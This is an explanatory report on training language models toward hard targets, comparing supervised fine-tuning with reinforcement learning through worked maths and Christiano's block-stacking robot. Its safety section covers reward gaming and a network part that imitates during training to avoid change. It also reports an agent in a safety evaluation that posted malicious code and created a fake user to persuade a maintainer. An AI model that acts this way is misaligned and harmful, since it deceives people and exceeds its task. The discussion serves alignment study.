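# Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for outputs a language model finds hard to imitate

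## Two ways to train a model on example outputs

After general training on large amounts of text, a language model can still learn particular behaviours from examples, such as a house style, an output format or a way of working through mathematics problems. Two families of methods for this are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT raises the probability that the model writes the exact text of each example. RL has the model write its own attempts, scores each one, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score measures how closely an attempt resembles the example, RL can use the same examples as SFT.

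SFT is the usual choice because it needs little compute and is stable. The argument for RL is that copying works badly when examples are very improbable under the model or far beyond its abilities, while scoring the model's attempts against those examples can still teach it the behaviour. In this report, the *target* is the example output, and the *teacher* is the person or stronger model who wrote it. The *policy* is the model being trained, which is called the *student* when the contrast with a teacher matters. *Distillation* is training a student on a teacher's outputs or probabilities.

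### The probability of a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries. Given a prompt x and the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Generating text means drawing one token according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating. The probability of a whole text y with tokens y₁ to yₘ is therefore a product:

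p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that drawing tokens one at a time gives an exact sample from the distribution over complete texts. One can therefore treat the policy as choosing either tokens or whole outputs, whichever is more convenient.

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-word description of the sea and the target is "cold grey iron", with each word a single token. The policy gives "cold" a probability of 0.5, then "grey" 0.2, then "iron" 0.01. The target's probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the policy would write it about once in a thousand tries.

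Long texts have tiny probabilities whatever their quality. A text of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁶, even though each token is likely. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore a poor guide to whether a target is unusual for the policy. Probability per token is more informative, ideally compared with the same measure for outputs the policy wrote itself.

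### Copying the target

SFT minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to the target's tokens. For the three-word target, with natural logarithms:

| Target token | Probability | −ln(probability) | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cold | 0.5 | 0.69 | 10% |
| grey | 0.2 | 1.61 | 23% |
| iron | 0.01 | 4.61 | 67% |

The total is 6.91 and the average is 2.30. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, which is 10 here. This means that, on average over this target, the policy is as uncertain as if it were choosing uniformly among ten tokens.

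The last token supplies two thirds of the loss. Doubling any token's probability lowers the total by 0.69, so raising "iron" from 0.01 to 0.02 helps as much as raising "cold" from 0.5 to 1. A token's loss, −ln(p), grows without limit as p approaches zero, though the size of the loss alone doesn't show how strongly the token affects the model's parameters. Cross-entropy also treats tokens the same way whatever their purpose. The blogger nrehiew points out in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that a mathematical operator on which the solution depends and a filler word like "therefore" are both just tokens whose probability should rise.

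When SFT computes the probability of "iron", the preceding words are always the target's "cold grey", even if the policy would have started with "vast blue" on its own. This is called teacher forcing. It lets the computer process every position of a target at once, but it never trains the policy to continue from its own words.

### Scoring the policy's own attempts

In RL, the policy writes several complete outputs, or *rollouts*, for a prompt. A program, a person or another model assigns each rollout a numerical reward. The update makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The objective is to maximise the expected reward over outputs sampled from the policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic algorithm, REINFORCE, which computes the parameter change that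 would raise each rollout's log-probability and multiplies that change by the rollout's reward. Subtracting the average of the other rollouts' rewards reduces noise in the estimate without changing its expected direction.

The two methods are closely related. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes both updates as one formula, in which the gradient of the log-probability of some text is multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In RL, the text comes from the policy and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative.

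The same paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm behind many later experiments. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and gives each an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, works through four attempts at a mathematics question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% from its old value in one step, and a penalty usually discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. If all four attempts score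 the same, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal.

### Whose text the policy learns from

Training is *on-policy* when the policy learns from its own rollouts and *off-policy* when the text comes from another source. SFT on a teacher's targets is off-policy, and RL as described above is on-policy. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) counts even rollouts from an earlier version of the student as off-policy.

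*On-Policy Distillation*, from the company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but they occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy RL is more like playing without a coach, because the player gets feedback on their own games, once per game.

Researchers have not settled how much the grandmaster problem hurts performance. In a worst-case analysis that Song and Zheng cite, a student that errs at a small rate ε in the situations its teacher visits can fall behind the teacher by an amount of order εT² over T steps, because one mistake leads to situations that no example covers. Zeng and colleagues cite a more favourable theoretical result, in which the guarantees for a policy that minimises the SFT loss exactly do not worsen with length. But no one can minimise that loss exactly for a neural network, and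 they know of no study of how the remaining error affects the result. The problem therefore remains a concern for long targets, though the quadratic figure is only a worst-case bound.

On-policy distillation is a hybrid of the two. The student model writes the rollout, and a teacher model grades each token by the probability it would have given that token. The usual form requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Someone who has only finished texts, especially texts written by people, has no such probabilities and must derive a score from the texts themselves.

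### Two measures of the gap between teacher and student

A teacher rarely has just one possible output for a prompt, so the thing to imitate is really a distribution. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between them, and it has two directions:

- Forward KL = the sum over outputs of p × ln(p ÷ q)
- Reverse KL = the sum over outputs of q × ln(q ÷ p)

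The weights in front of the logarithms make the difference. Forward KL averages over what the teacher does and reverse KL over what the student does. Take a prompt with only two possible outputs, A and B:

| Teacher (A, B) | Student (A, B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the top row, the student almost never produces B, which the teacher produces half the time, and forward KL is larger than reverse KL. If the student never produced B, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would reach only 0.69. In the bottom row, half the time the student produces an output that the teacher almost never does, and reverse KL is larger.

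SFT minimises forward KL. The expected cross-entropy on a teacher's outputs equals the teacher's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) plus the forward KL. In the top row, that is 0.69 + 1.61, or about 2.3. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy must lower the forward KL. This equality holds on average over the teacher's full distribution, but a dataset with one target per prompt contains only a single sample from it. For that prompt alone, a policy minimises the loss by always producing the target verbatim.

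RL connects to the reverse direction once it includes the drift penalty. Let β be the weight on that penalty. Zeng and colleagues give the policy that best trades reward against drift:

best policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(reward(y) ÷ β)

Maximising reward minus penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL between the policy and this reweighted distribution. The reweighting only scales the probabilities that the reference model already assigns to outputs. Suppose β is 0.1 and one output earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. Its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. An output that started at one in ten thousand would then appear about 69% of the time, but one that started at one in a billion would appear only about once in 45,000 outputs. These figures describe the ideal end point, which actual training reaches only if it samples the rewarded output.

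### Two rewards and two sorts of difficult target

An *outcome reward* scores whether the final answer is correct, however the model reached it. A *similarity reward* scores how closely a rollout resembles the target, by shared wording, closeness in meaning or some other measure. Some systems use both. For questions about medical images, *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) combines a reward for a final answer that matches exactly with a reward for reasoning that resembles the reference reasoning.

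Outcome rewards and similarity rewards behave very differently on hard problems. If a policy makes four attempts and gets the final answer wrong every time, the outcome rewards are all 0 and give GRPO no learning signal. If the similarity scores for those attempts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, so the update favors the fourth attempt over the others. Whether that improves the model depends on the score, because a correct solution by an unusual route can resemble the target less than a wrong one that uses similar phrasing.

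Targets can be difficult for two reasons that call for different remedies. A *low-probability target* is one the model would rarely write now but could learn to write. For example, a model that always answers in polished paragraphs may give almost no probability to terse lower-case notes, even though it is capable of writing them. An *out-of-reach target* is one the model cannot learn to produce reliably with its capacity and the training available. For a small model, an example might be the correct product of two twelve-digit numbers with no working shown.

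Probability alone does not separate the two, because a long proof can have a good average probability, with mostly routine tokens, and still depend on three or four choices the policy has no means of getting right. A low success rate does not separate them either. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) defines hard problems as those where the share of correct answers among k sampled attempts is at or near zero. This is a useful working definition, but it describes the current policy, not what more training would do. A model's reach also depends on more than its size. Song and Zheng treat the capacity gap between teacher and student as a matter of training resources as well as parameter counts.

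The sea example shows an advantage of each method. If only an exact match earned a reward, the policy would need about a thousand rollouts to produce "cold grey iron" once, and a group of eight would contain it less than 1% of the time. SFT trains on the phrase directly because it is in the data. A similarity reward can give partial credit to "cold grey steel", which the policy may already write quite often, whereas the SFT loss depends only on the probability of the exact target. Given the same examples, when does scoring attempts against them teach a policy something that copying them does not?

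## What imitation settles for when the target is out of reach

In one such case, the policy cannot produce the target at all. Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to build a small tower of blocks. The person takes about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5% of trials, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can build the tower too, but only by taking ten seconds, and it can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

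Anyone who wants towers would have the robot stack slowly. But the person it imitates never stacks slowly and sometimes fails, so failing is the closest the robot can get to the person's behavior. Christiano concludes that, under many natural definitions of the "best" imitation, the robot should fail every time.

In a May 2016 version, Christiano had the person succeed 99% of the time, while the robot knocked its tower over whenever it tried to stack quickly. That robot fails because it attempts what it has seen but can't do it.

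This is probably closer to what happens with a language model. Take the earlier example of a small model multiplying two twelve-digit numbers. Suppose the teacher writes correct products with no working, and the small model could get them right only by writing out the long multiplication. SFT on the bare products trains it to answer immediately. It would probably learn the right length and last digit, and guess most of the other digits. The targets never include the written working, which is this model's version of slow stacking.

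### The arithmetic of failing

Here the person is the teacher and the robot is the policy, and each trial ends in a fast tower, a slow tower or a collapse. We assume the person stacks slowly once in a million trials, because a probability of exactly zero would make some of the sums infinite.

A robot that always fails has a reverse KL of ln(1 ÷ 0.05), or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, for one that always stacks slowly. By this measure, always failing is much closer to the person's behavior. The robot with the lowest reverse KL keeps the person's ratio of slow towers to collapses, about one slow tower in 50,000 trials.

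SFT minimises forward KL, which runs into a different difficulty. If the robot never builds a fast tower, forward KL is infinite whatever else it does. To get a usable comparison, give the robot a one-in-a-million chance of a fast tower that training cannot change. The cross-entropy is then:

0.95 × ln(1,000,000) − 0.05 × ln(probability of a collapse)

The person's slow towers are too rare to affect the sum. The first term is 13.12 for every robot, and the second is smallest when the robot always fails.

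| Robot | Reverse KL | Cross-entropy | Towers standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always fails | 3.00 | 13.12 | 0% |
| Stacks slowly half the time | 7.71 | 13.16 | 50% |
| Stacks slowly 99% of the time | 13.65 | 13.35 | 99% |

Giving probability to slow towers doesn't lower the cross-entropy loss, so the robot shifts all the probability it can to failing. Nearly all of the loss comes from fast towers that the robot can't build, and going from 99% standing towers to none lowers it by only 0.23. Someone watching the loss would see it stay high and barely change while the robot became useless.

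Deleting the failed demonstrations removes the incentive to fail but adds no incentive to stack slowly. Every robot in the table then has the same loss, 13.8, so the robot's behaviour depends on its habits before training and on how it generalises. If it generalises by trying to build towers quickly, they fall.

All of this depends on the limit being fixed. If training can raise the chance of a fast tower, the loss falls from 13.12 to 0.20 as the robot comes to match the person. The argument is therefore no reason to think SFT can't teach a target just because the model would rarely write it now. A starting probability of one in a million gives the same initial loss as a permanent limit of one in a million, but failing is the best available imitation only if the limit is permanent.

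The limit doesn't have to be that severe. If the robot could build fast towers in at most half of its trials, minimising the loss would make all the other trials end in collapses rather than slow towers.

If the person operated the robot by remote control, every demonstration would be something its body can do, but Christiano replies that the body is only one of the possible limits. The network may have too little capacity or too few examples, training may get stuck, or the robot's earlier experience may include nothing like the person's method. Christiano also proposed, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, that the person could do the task in a way that is easier to copy.

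Imitation learning researchers call this problem misspecification. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, define it as the case where the learner's set of possible policies doesn't contain the expert's policy. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes the resulting error. (A target can also be out of reach because of too little training, which misspecification doesn't cover.) The paper argues that because the learner must make some mistakes, it has to try things out to discover which ones are serious. The sensible goal is then to do as well as the best policy the learner can carry out.

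Trying things out is not enough by itself, however. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compare the learner with the expert under whichever reward makes the learner look worst, chosen from a class of candidate rewards. For a self-driving car, the class might include rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and obeying speed limits. With the blocks, the answer depends on the class:

- If the only candidate is 1 for a standing tower and 0 otherwise, the person averages 0.95. The always-failing robot falls 0.95 short, and the always-slow robot comes out 0.05 ahead.
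- If every reward between 0 and 1 is a candidate, one of them pays for fast towers and collapses but not for slow towers. The always-slow robot now falls 1.0 short, while the always-failing robot still falls 0.95 short. (A robot that fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly ties with it.)

Somebody has to decide that the tower matters and the speed doesn't.

### Rewarding resemblance

Christiano proposed falling back on maximisation. One option is to infer what the person is trying to achieve and maximise that. Another is to maximise a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, which is a similarity reward.

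Suppose the trainer compares each of the robot's attempts with a randomly chosen demonstration. The average score is 0.95 times the score against a success plus 0.05 times the score against a failure. Here are two ways the scoring might go:

| What the score mostly measures | Robot's attempt | Against a success | Against a failure | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The finished tower | Slow tower | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.765 |
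| The finished tower | Collapse | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.145 |
| The motion and its speed | Slow tower | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| The motion and its speed | Collapse | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.62 |

When the score mostly measures the tower, slow stacking scores 0.765 and failing scores 0.145. RL on that score would favour slow stacking, which the person has almost never demonstrated. When the score compares the motion second by second, failing scores 0.62 and slow stacking scores 0.29, because a robot that is about to fail moves just like the person until the second block, while a slow robot is out of step almost from the start.

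With these scores against failed demonstrations, slow stacking wins if it scores only about 0.05 higher than a collapse on resemblance to a successful demonstration.

A similarity reward can also settle a trade-off that cross-entropy handles badly. Suppose the robot can sometimes build a tower quickly. That tower scores 1.0 when compared with a success and 0.1 when compared with a failure, for an average of 0.955. Under the score for finished towers, quick attempts beat slow stacking only if more than about 77% of them succeed, so a robot that succeeds half the time should stack slowly.

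The same choice arises with text. A page of long multiplication that ends in the right product gets full marks if only the final number is scored. If the score is instead the share of characters in common with the target, a wrong 24-digit number might score higher than that page.

The demonstrations alone aren't enough to determine which score to use. Christiano gives the example of a person who always builds a perfect tower quickly. Those demonstrations don't show how much quality to give up for speed, or whether height or stability matters more when the robot can't manage both. Whoever designs the score has to learn that another way, such as by asking the teacher.

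Avoiding the decision by training a second model as a judge brings back the original problem. As in adversarial imitation, the judge learns to tell the person's attempts from the robot's, and the robot earns a reward for fooling it.

Suppose the judge sees equal numbers of attempts from the person and the robot, and accurately reports the probability that each attempt is the person's. The person almost never stacks slowly, so every slow tower gets a near-zero probability. The person fails 5% of the time, so a collapse gets 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%, if the robot always fails, and 50% if the robot also fails 5% of the time. A collapse therefore earns more reward than a slow tower whatever the robot's current mix of the two, and training pushes the robot towards failing. The robot needs to be scored on what the attempt achieved instead.

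### Teachers abler than the student

Christiano later explained that the main motivation for *Against mimicry* was a plan to have a person work with AI assistants, so that together they make better decisions than the person could alone, and then train a new model to imitate the whole team. The new model becomes the next assistant, and the process repeats. Because the team includes the current model plus a person, the teacher is more capable than the student by design. Distilling a large model into a small one can also create this kind of gap.

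A model can be unable to imitate a teacher exactly even when the teacher is less capable overall. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that imitating someone exactly is generally harder than surpassing their skill. It is harder to build a Go program that a scholar couldn't tell apart from the master Shuusaku than to build one that would beat him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A commenter, Eli, explains that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone but few, perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from them.

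If five moves are equally good and the student can't tell which one Shuusaku would pick, the choice adds ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, to the cross-entropy loss. Learning Shuusaku's habits would lower that loss without helping the student win. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky's point and took it as a reason not to rely on perfect imitation.

The block-stacking robot learns everything it can from its teacher, but all it can learn is how to fail at the task. A defender of imitation could fairly reply that this is what a good imitator does, and that wanting the robot to solve the task instead means wanting a different kind of system.

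### The safety case for copying

The alternative is a system that maximises a score, which safety researchers have reasons to be wary of. Christiano saw the main attraction of a system that imitates its user as the promise that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't try to take over the world unless its user would.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a system that took total control over humanity and then allowed human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did.

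Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that something inside an imitator could take control of it. In one, part of the network has its own goals, imitates well during training to avoid being changed, and acts on those goals later. They reply that during training, this part would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating. Training would tend to replace it with a constant, which could do that equally well. They admit that this reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. They consider RL agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous than imitators, because developers train those agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

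Their argument depends on an advanced imitator imitating well, which the block-stacking robot can't do. Christiano thinks that an imperfect copy isn't guaranteed to do only what the person would do, and that nobody should want that guarantee anyway. It would forbid the robot from stacking blocks slowly, for example, because the person wouldn't stack them that way.

How safe an imperfect copy of a person is depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would still mostly trust a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ. Knowing only that people can't tell the copy from the original gives no protection against harms that people can't detect. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* is more hopeful about faithful copies, but it too requires the copy to keep acting like the person in new situations and over long runs, which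 it describes as a hard problem.

Maximising a score is also risky, because RL reinforces any output that scores well, including one that exploits a mistake in the scoring. Christiano was still warning about this in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. It posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then created a second agent that posed as a user and helped persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. The agent was working on a task, not imitating examples, so the episode is little evidence about how similarity rewards behave. A similarity reward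 requires outputs to resemble a teacher's, but only in the respects that the score measures.

As a compromise, Christiano has suggested maximising the score while a KL limit keeps the policy close to an attempted imitation. The drift penalty described earlier has this effect if the reference model is the imitator.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, doubt that this would restrain a very capable system. The imitator only predicts what a trusted person would do. In a situation unlike its training data, a cautious imitator can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives one such action a 1% chance, a policy that matches the imitator exactly will take that action 1% of the time, with zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the person.

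They prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator. Once something unprecedented happens, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying within a modest KL divergence of the imitator, as long as short programs can describe the reward and the event. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and they become rarer extremely slowly.

The experimental evidence is less worrying than the theory. Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral-8x7B with RL and found that the training exploited the base model's failure to rule out simple behaviours, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), one participant relayed a colleague's summary that models stay close to their base model, as measured by KL divergence, on their original training data. That is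 reassuring about familiar text, but the theoretical worry is about unfamiliar situations. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though they had no practical version to test.

A tight limit can also prevent the similarity reward from correcting the failures that imitation leaves behind. Suppose that after imitation the robot fails almost every time and stacks slowly once in a million trials. Slow stacking scores 0.62 higher than failing on the score for finished towers. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the best policy has odds of slow stacking that are e^6.2, or about 490, times higher than before, but the robot still fails more than 99.9% of the time. Slow stacking becomes more common than failure only when β drops below about 0.045, and a weaker penalty gives less protection.

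The trainer could instead use the robot's policy from before imitation as the reference. If that policy stacked slowly in 1% of trials, the same β of 0.1 would raise slow stacking to about 83%. But the penalty would then keep the robot close to that earlier policy, and staying close to it is only as safe as the policy itself was.

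## How a low probability changes the training signal

A stronger training signal would not have helped the block-stacking robot, which could never build a fast tower, but it can help when the target has a low probability. SFT gives the stronger signal for such targets, contrary to the assumption behind the simple case for RL. The SFT gradient is largest for the targets the policy is least likely to produce, while RL with an exact-match reward barely changes the policy.

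### The two gradients

A model first gives every option a real-number score, its *logit*, written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

Training changes the logits, and the gradient gives the size and direction of the push on each one.

SFT maximises ln p(target), which is the target's logit minus the logarithm of the sum in brackets. Differentiating gives:

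- Push on the target's logit = 1 − p(target)
- Push on any other logit = −(that option's probability)

RL maximises the expected reward, V = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …. Raising logit i a little raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers each other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on V gives:

- Push on logit i = pᵢ × (rᵢ − V)

The important difference is that RL scales the push on each output by its probability pᵢ, so an output that appears once in a thousand rollouts contributes very little on average. SFT trains on the target without having to sample it first. If only an exact match earns a reward of 1, V equals the target's probability p, and the RL push on the target is p × (1 − p).

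### Cold grey iron and cold grey steel

In the earlier example of a three-word description of the sea, the target, "cold grey iron", has a probability of 0.001. Suppose the policy writes the near miss "cold grey steel" with probability 0.099 and the unrelated "vast blue water" with probability 0.9. A similarity reward gives the three outputs 1, 0.6 and 0 respectively. For now, each output has its own logit.

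| Output | Probability | SFT push | Exact-match push | Similarity push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cold grey iron | 0.001 | +0.999 | +0.001 | +0.0009 |
| cold grey steel | 0.099 | −0.099 | −0.0001 | +0.053 |
| vast blue water | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.0009 | −0.054 |

When the target has a probability of 0.001, its gradient under SFT is about a thousand times larger than under exact-match RL. If we merge the other two outputs into one and follow the gradients, SFT raises the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 4 units of training time. Exact-match RL takes about 500, even if we compute its gradient exactly.

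The similarity reward produces a useful push, but nearly all of it goes to "cold grey steel". The push on the target itself is slightly weaker than under exact match, because that near miss raises the average reward against which the target is compared. With separate logits, the target's probability falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,000 by the time "vast blue water" is down to 1%.

Real models write token by token, so learning "cold grey steel" also teaches most of "cold grey iron", which shares its first two words. If "cold grey" becomes nearly certain and the policy still follows it with "iron" 1% of the time, the probability of the target, "cold grey iron", has risen from one in 1,000 to one in 100. At the third word only "iron" and "steel" compete, and the expected update favours "iron". In a sampled run, though, only the groups that happen to contain "iron" push the policy towards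 it.

A similarity reward first trains the policy to produce outputs that are close to the target but don't match it. The policy learns to produce the target itself only if what it learns from those near misses carries over.

### SFT as reinforcement learning with a strange reward

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the policy's own outputs. The trick is to multiply and divide by the policy's probability:

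gradient of ln p(target) = average over y drawn from the policy of [match(y) ÷ p(y)] × gradient of ln p(y)

Here match(y) is 1 if y is exactly the target and 0 otherwise. SFT is therefore a policy gradient whose reward is 1/p for the target and zero for everything else. The model produces "Cold grey iron" once in a thousand tries, so the reward for it is 1,000.

Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalisation to this reward, which gives less likely targets more weight. They argue that the resulting gradients are too large, make training unstable and lead the model to overfit rare exact wordings.

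The push on the target token's logit never exceeds 1, even though the 1/p weight grows without limit as p approaches zero. At p = 0.001 the weight is 1,000, but the model would sample the token only about once in a thousand tries, so the two cancel. Estimating this gradient by sampling would be very noisy, but SFT avoids that noise by reading the target from the dataset. Less likely target tokens still get a larger push, which is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9. Updates therefore depend most on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and in a long worked solution many of those are arbitrary choices of wording.

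Their remedy, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability the policy currently gives that token, and treats the multiplier as a constant when differentiating. That cancels the 1/p, so DFT maximises the token's probability instead of its logarithm. The push becomes p × (1 − p), the same as in exact-match RL but with no sampling. For the three words of the target:

| Target token | Probability | SFT push | DFT push |
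| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cold | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| grey | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| iron | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

"Iron" supplied two thirds of the SFT loss, but under DFT it gets the smallest update of the three. In effect, DFT trains the model on targets while giving little weight to their improbable parts.

DFT worked very well on mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged each model's accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. SFT lowered some scores. On Olympiad-level problems, the same model fell from 15.9% to 12.6% with SFT but rose to 27.1% with DFT. Better training data narrowed the gap, with SFT reaching 29.2% and DFT 38.2%. The tokens DFT left least likely were mostly commas and words such as "the" and "let", which fits the idea that training shouldn't push a model to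 match every connective.

### When the improbable part is the lesson

A low probability can also mean that the model hasn't learned the behaviour yet. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary cross-entropy with a loss that maximises plain probability, which is essentially DFT. It sorted tasks by how likely the target tokens were before training.

| Task and model | Average target probability before training | Cross-entropy | Plain probability |
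| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medical questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Figfont puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

Figfont puzzles involve words drawn in large letters made of ordinary characters, and Li and colleagues treat them as absent from the models' earlier training. The models learned nothing from these puzzles when the loss gave no extra weight to improbable tokens. In mathematics, however, training on improbable tokens hurt performance. Dropping every token with a probability below 0.2 from the ordinary loss raised the 7B model's score from 22.7% to 38.2%.

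This is a problem when the target has a low probability. The terse lower-case notes from earlier are improbable because of the tokens that make up their style, and DFT would weaken the training signal most on those tokens. Wu and colleagues expect ordinary SFT to remain more efficient for teaching facts.

DFT also reinforces the model's initial preferences, because its weights come from the model being trained. A token that starts out likely gets a larger update, becomes more likely and then gets a still larger weight. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) tracked tokens from 64 held-out examples and found that the probabilities of initially likely tokens rose to nearly 1, while those of the least likely fell towards 0. They then took the weights from a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model being trained. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that change alone raised the share of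 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.8 percentage points. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) keeps the changing weights but holds the policy close to its starting point, which makes training more stable.

Neither fix restores the training signal for a token that was improbable from the start. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that important tokens in specialised fields may start out unlikely, and they offer a second version that ranks each token by the total probability of the tokens more likely than it, instead of using its own probability. They also note that reweighting can do worse than plain SFT when there is little data.

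### A middle course

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, weight targets by how far the policy has moved, and not by how likely they are. Suppose a reference policy wrote many outputs and someone kept the good ones. The expected reward of the current policy is then proportional to the average over the kept outputs of this ratio:

ratio = policy's probability ÷ reference policy's probability

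Since x is always at least 1 + ln x, replacing the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's with 1 plus its logarithm gives a lower bound on the expected reward. Maximising that bound is equivalent to SFT. The bound is exact when the ratio is 1 and loosens as the policy moves away from the reference. At a ratio of 10, for example, 1 plus the logarithm is only 3.3.

*Importance-weighted SFT* tightens the bound by multiplying each target's loss by the ratio. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the rule to each token and keeps the ratio between 0.2 and 1.8. If the reference is the model before fine-tuning, every ratio starts at 1, so "iron" gets its full push of 0.99 at first. Later updates give more weight to targets that the policy has become more likely to produce.

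With importance weighting, Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, both better than SFT on the same data. The comparison with DFT is mixed. In tests by Wu and colleagues, DFT had the higher average on four of five models, while importance weighting scored higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 39.6% to DFT's 37.2%. On the smallest LLaMA model, importance weighting did worse than SFT. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where the models already gave most of the target text a high probability, so it doesn't show how well importance weighting works for a style or format the model almost never produces.

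### When every rollout earns the same reward

Exact match is an extreme case of a wider problem. Each push depends on rᵢ − V, so if the outputs the policy is likely to write all earn about the same reward, every push is small, even when that reward is low.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The constant depends on the output length and on how strongly the logits respond to the model's parameters. In the sea example, the standard deviation is 0.03 under exact match and 0.18 under the similarity reward. The similarity reward helps here only because it gives the likely outputs different scores. If it gave every rollout 0.3, the expected gradient would be zero.

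To rule out bad luck in sampling, Razin and colleagues used small classification tasks where they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they rewarded one label per example, which in some cases was a label the model had not learned. The models made almost no progress on those examples with RL but learned them quickly with SFT. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time RL needs grows at least as fast as 1 ÷ (standard deviation)², while the time SFT needs grows no faster than the logarithm of 1 ÷ (standard deviation).

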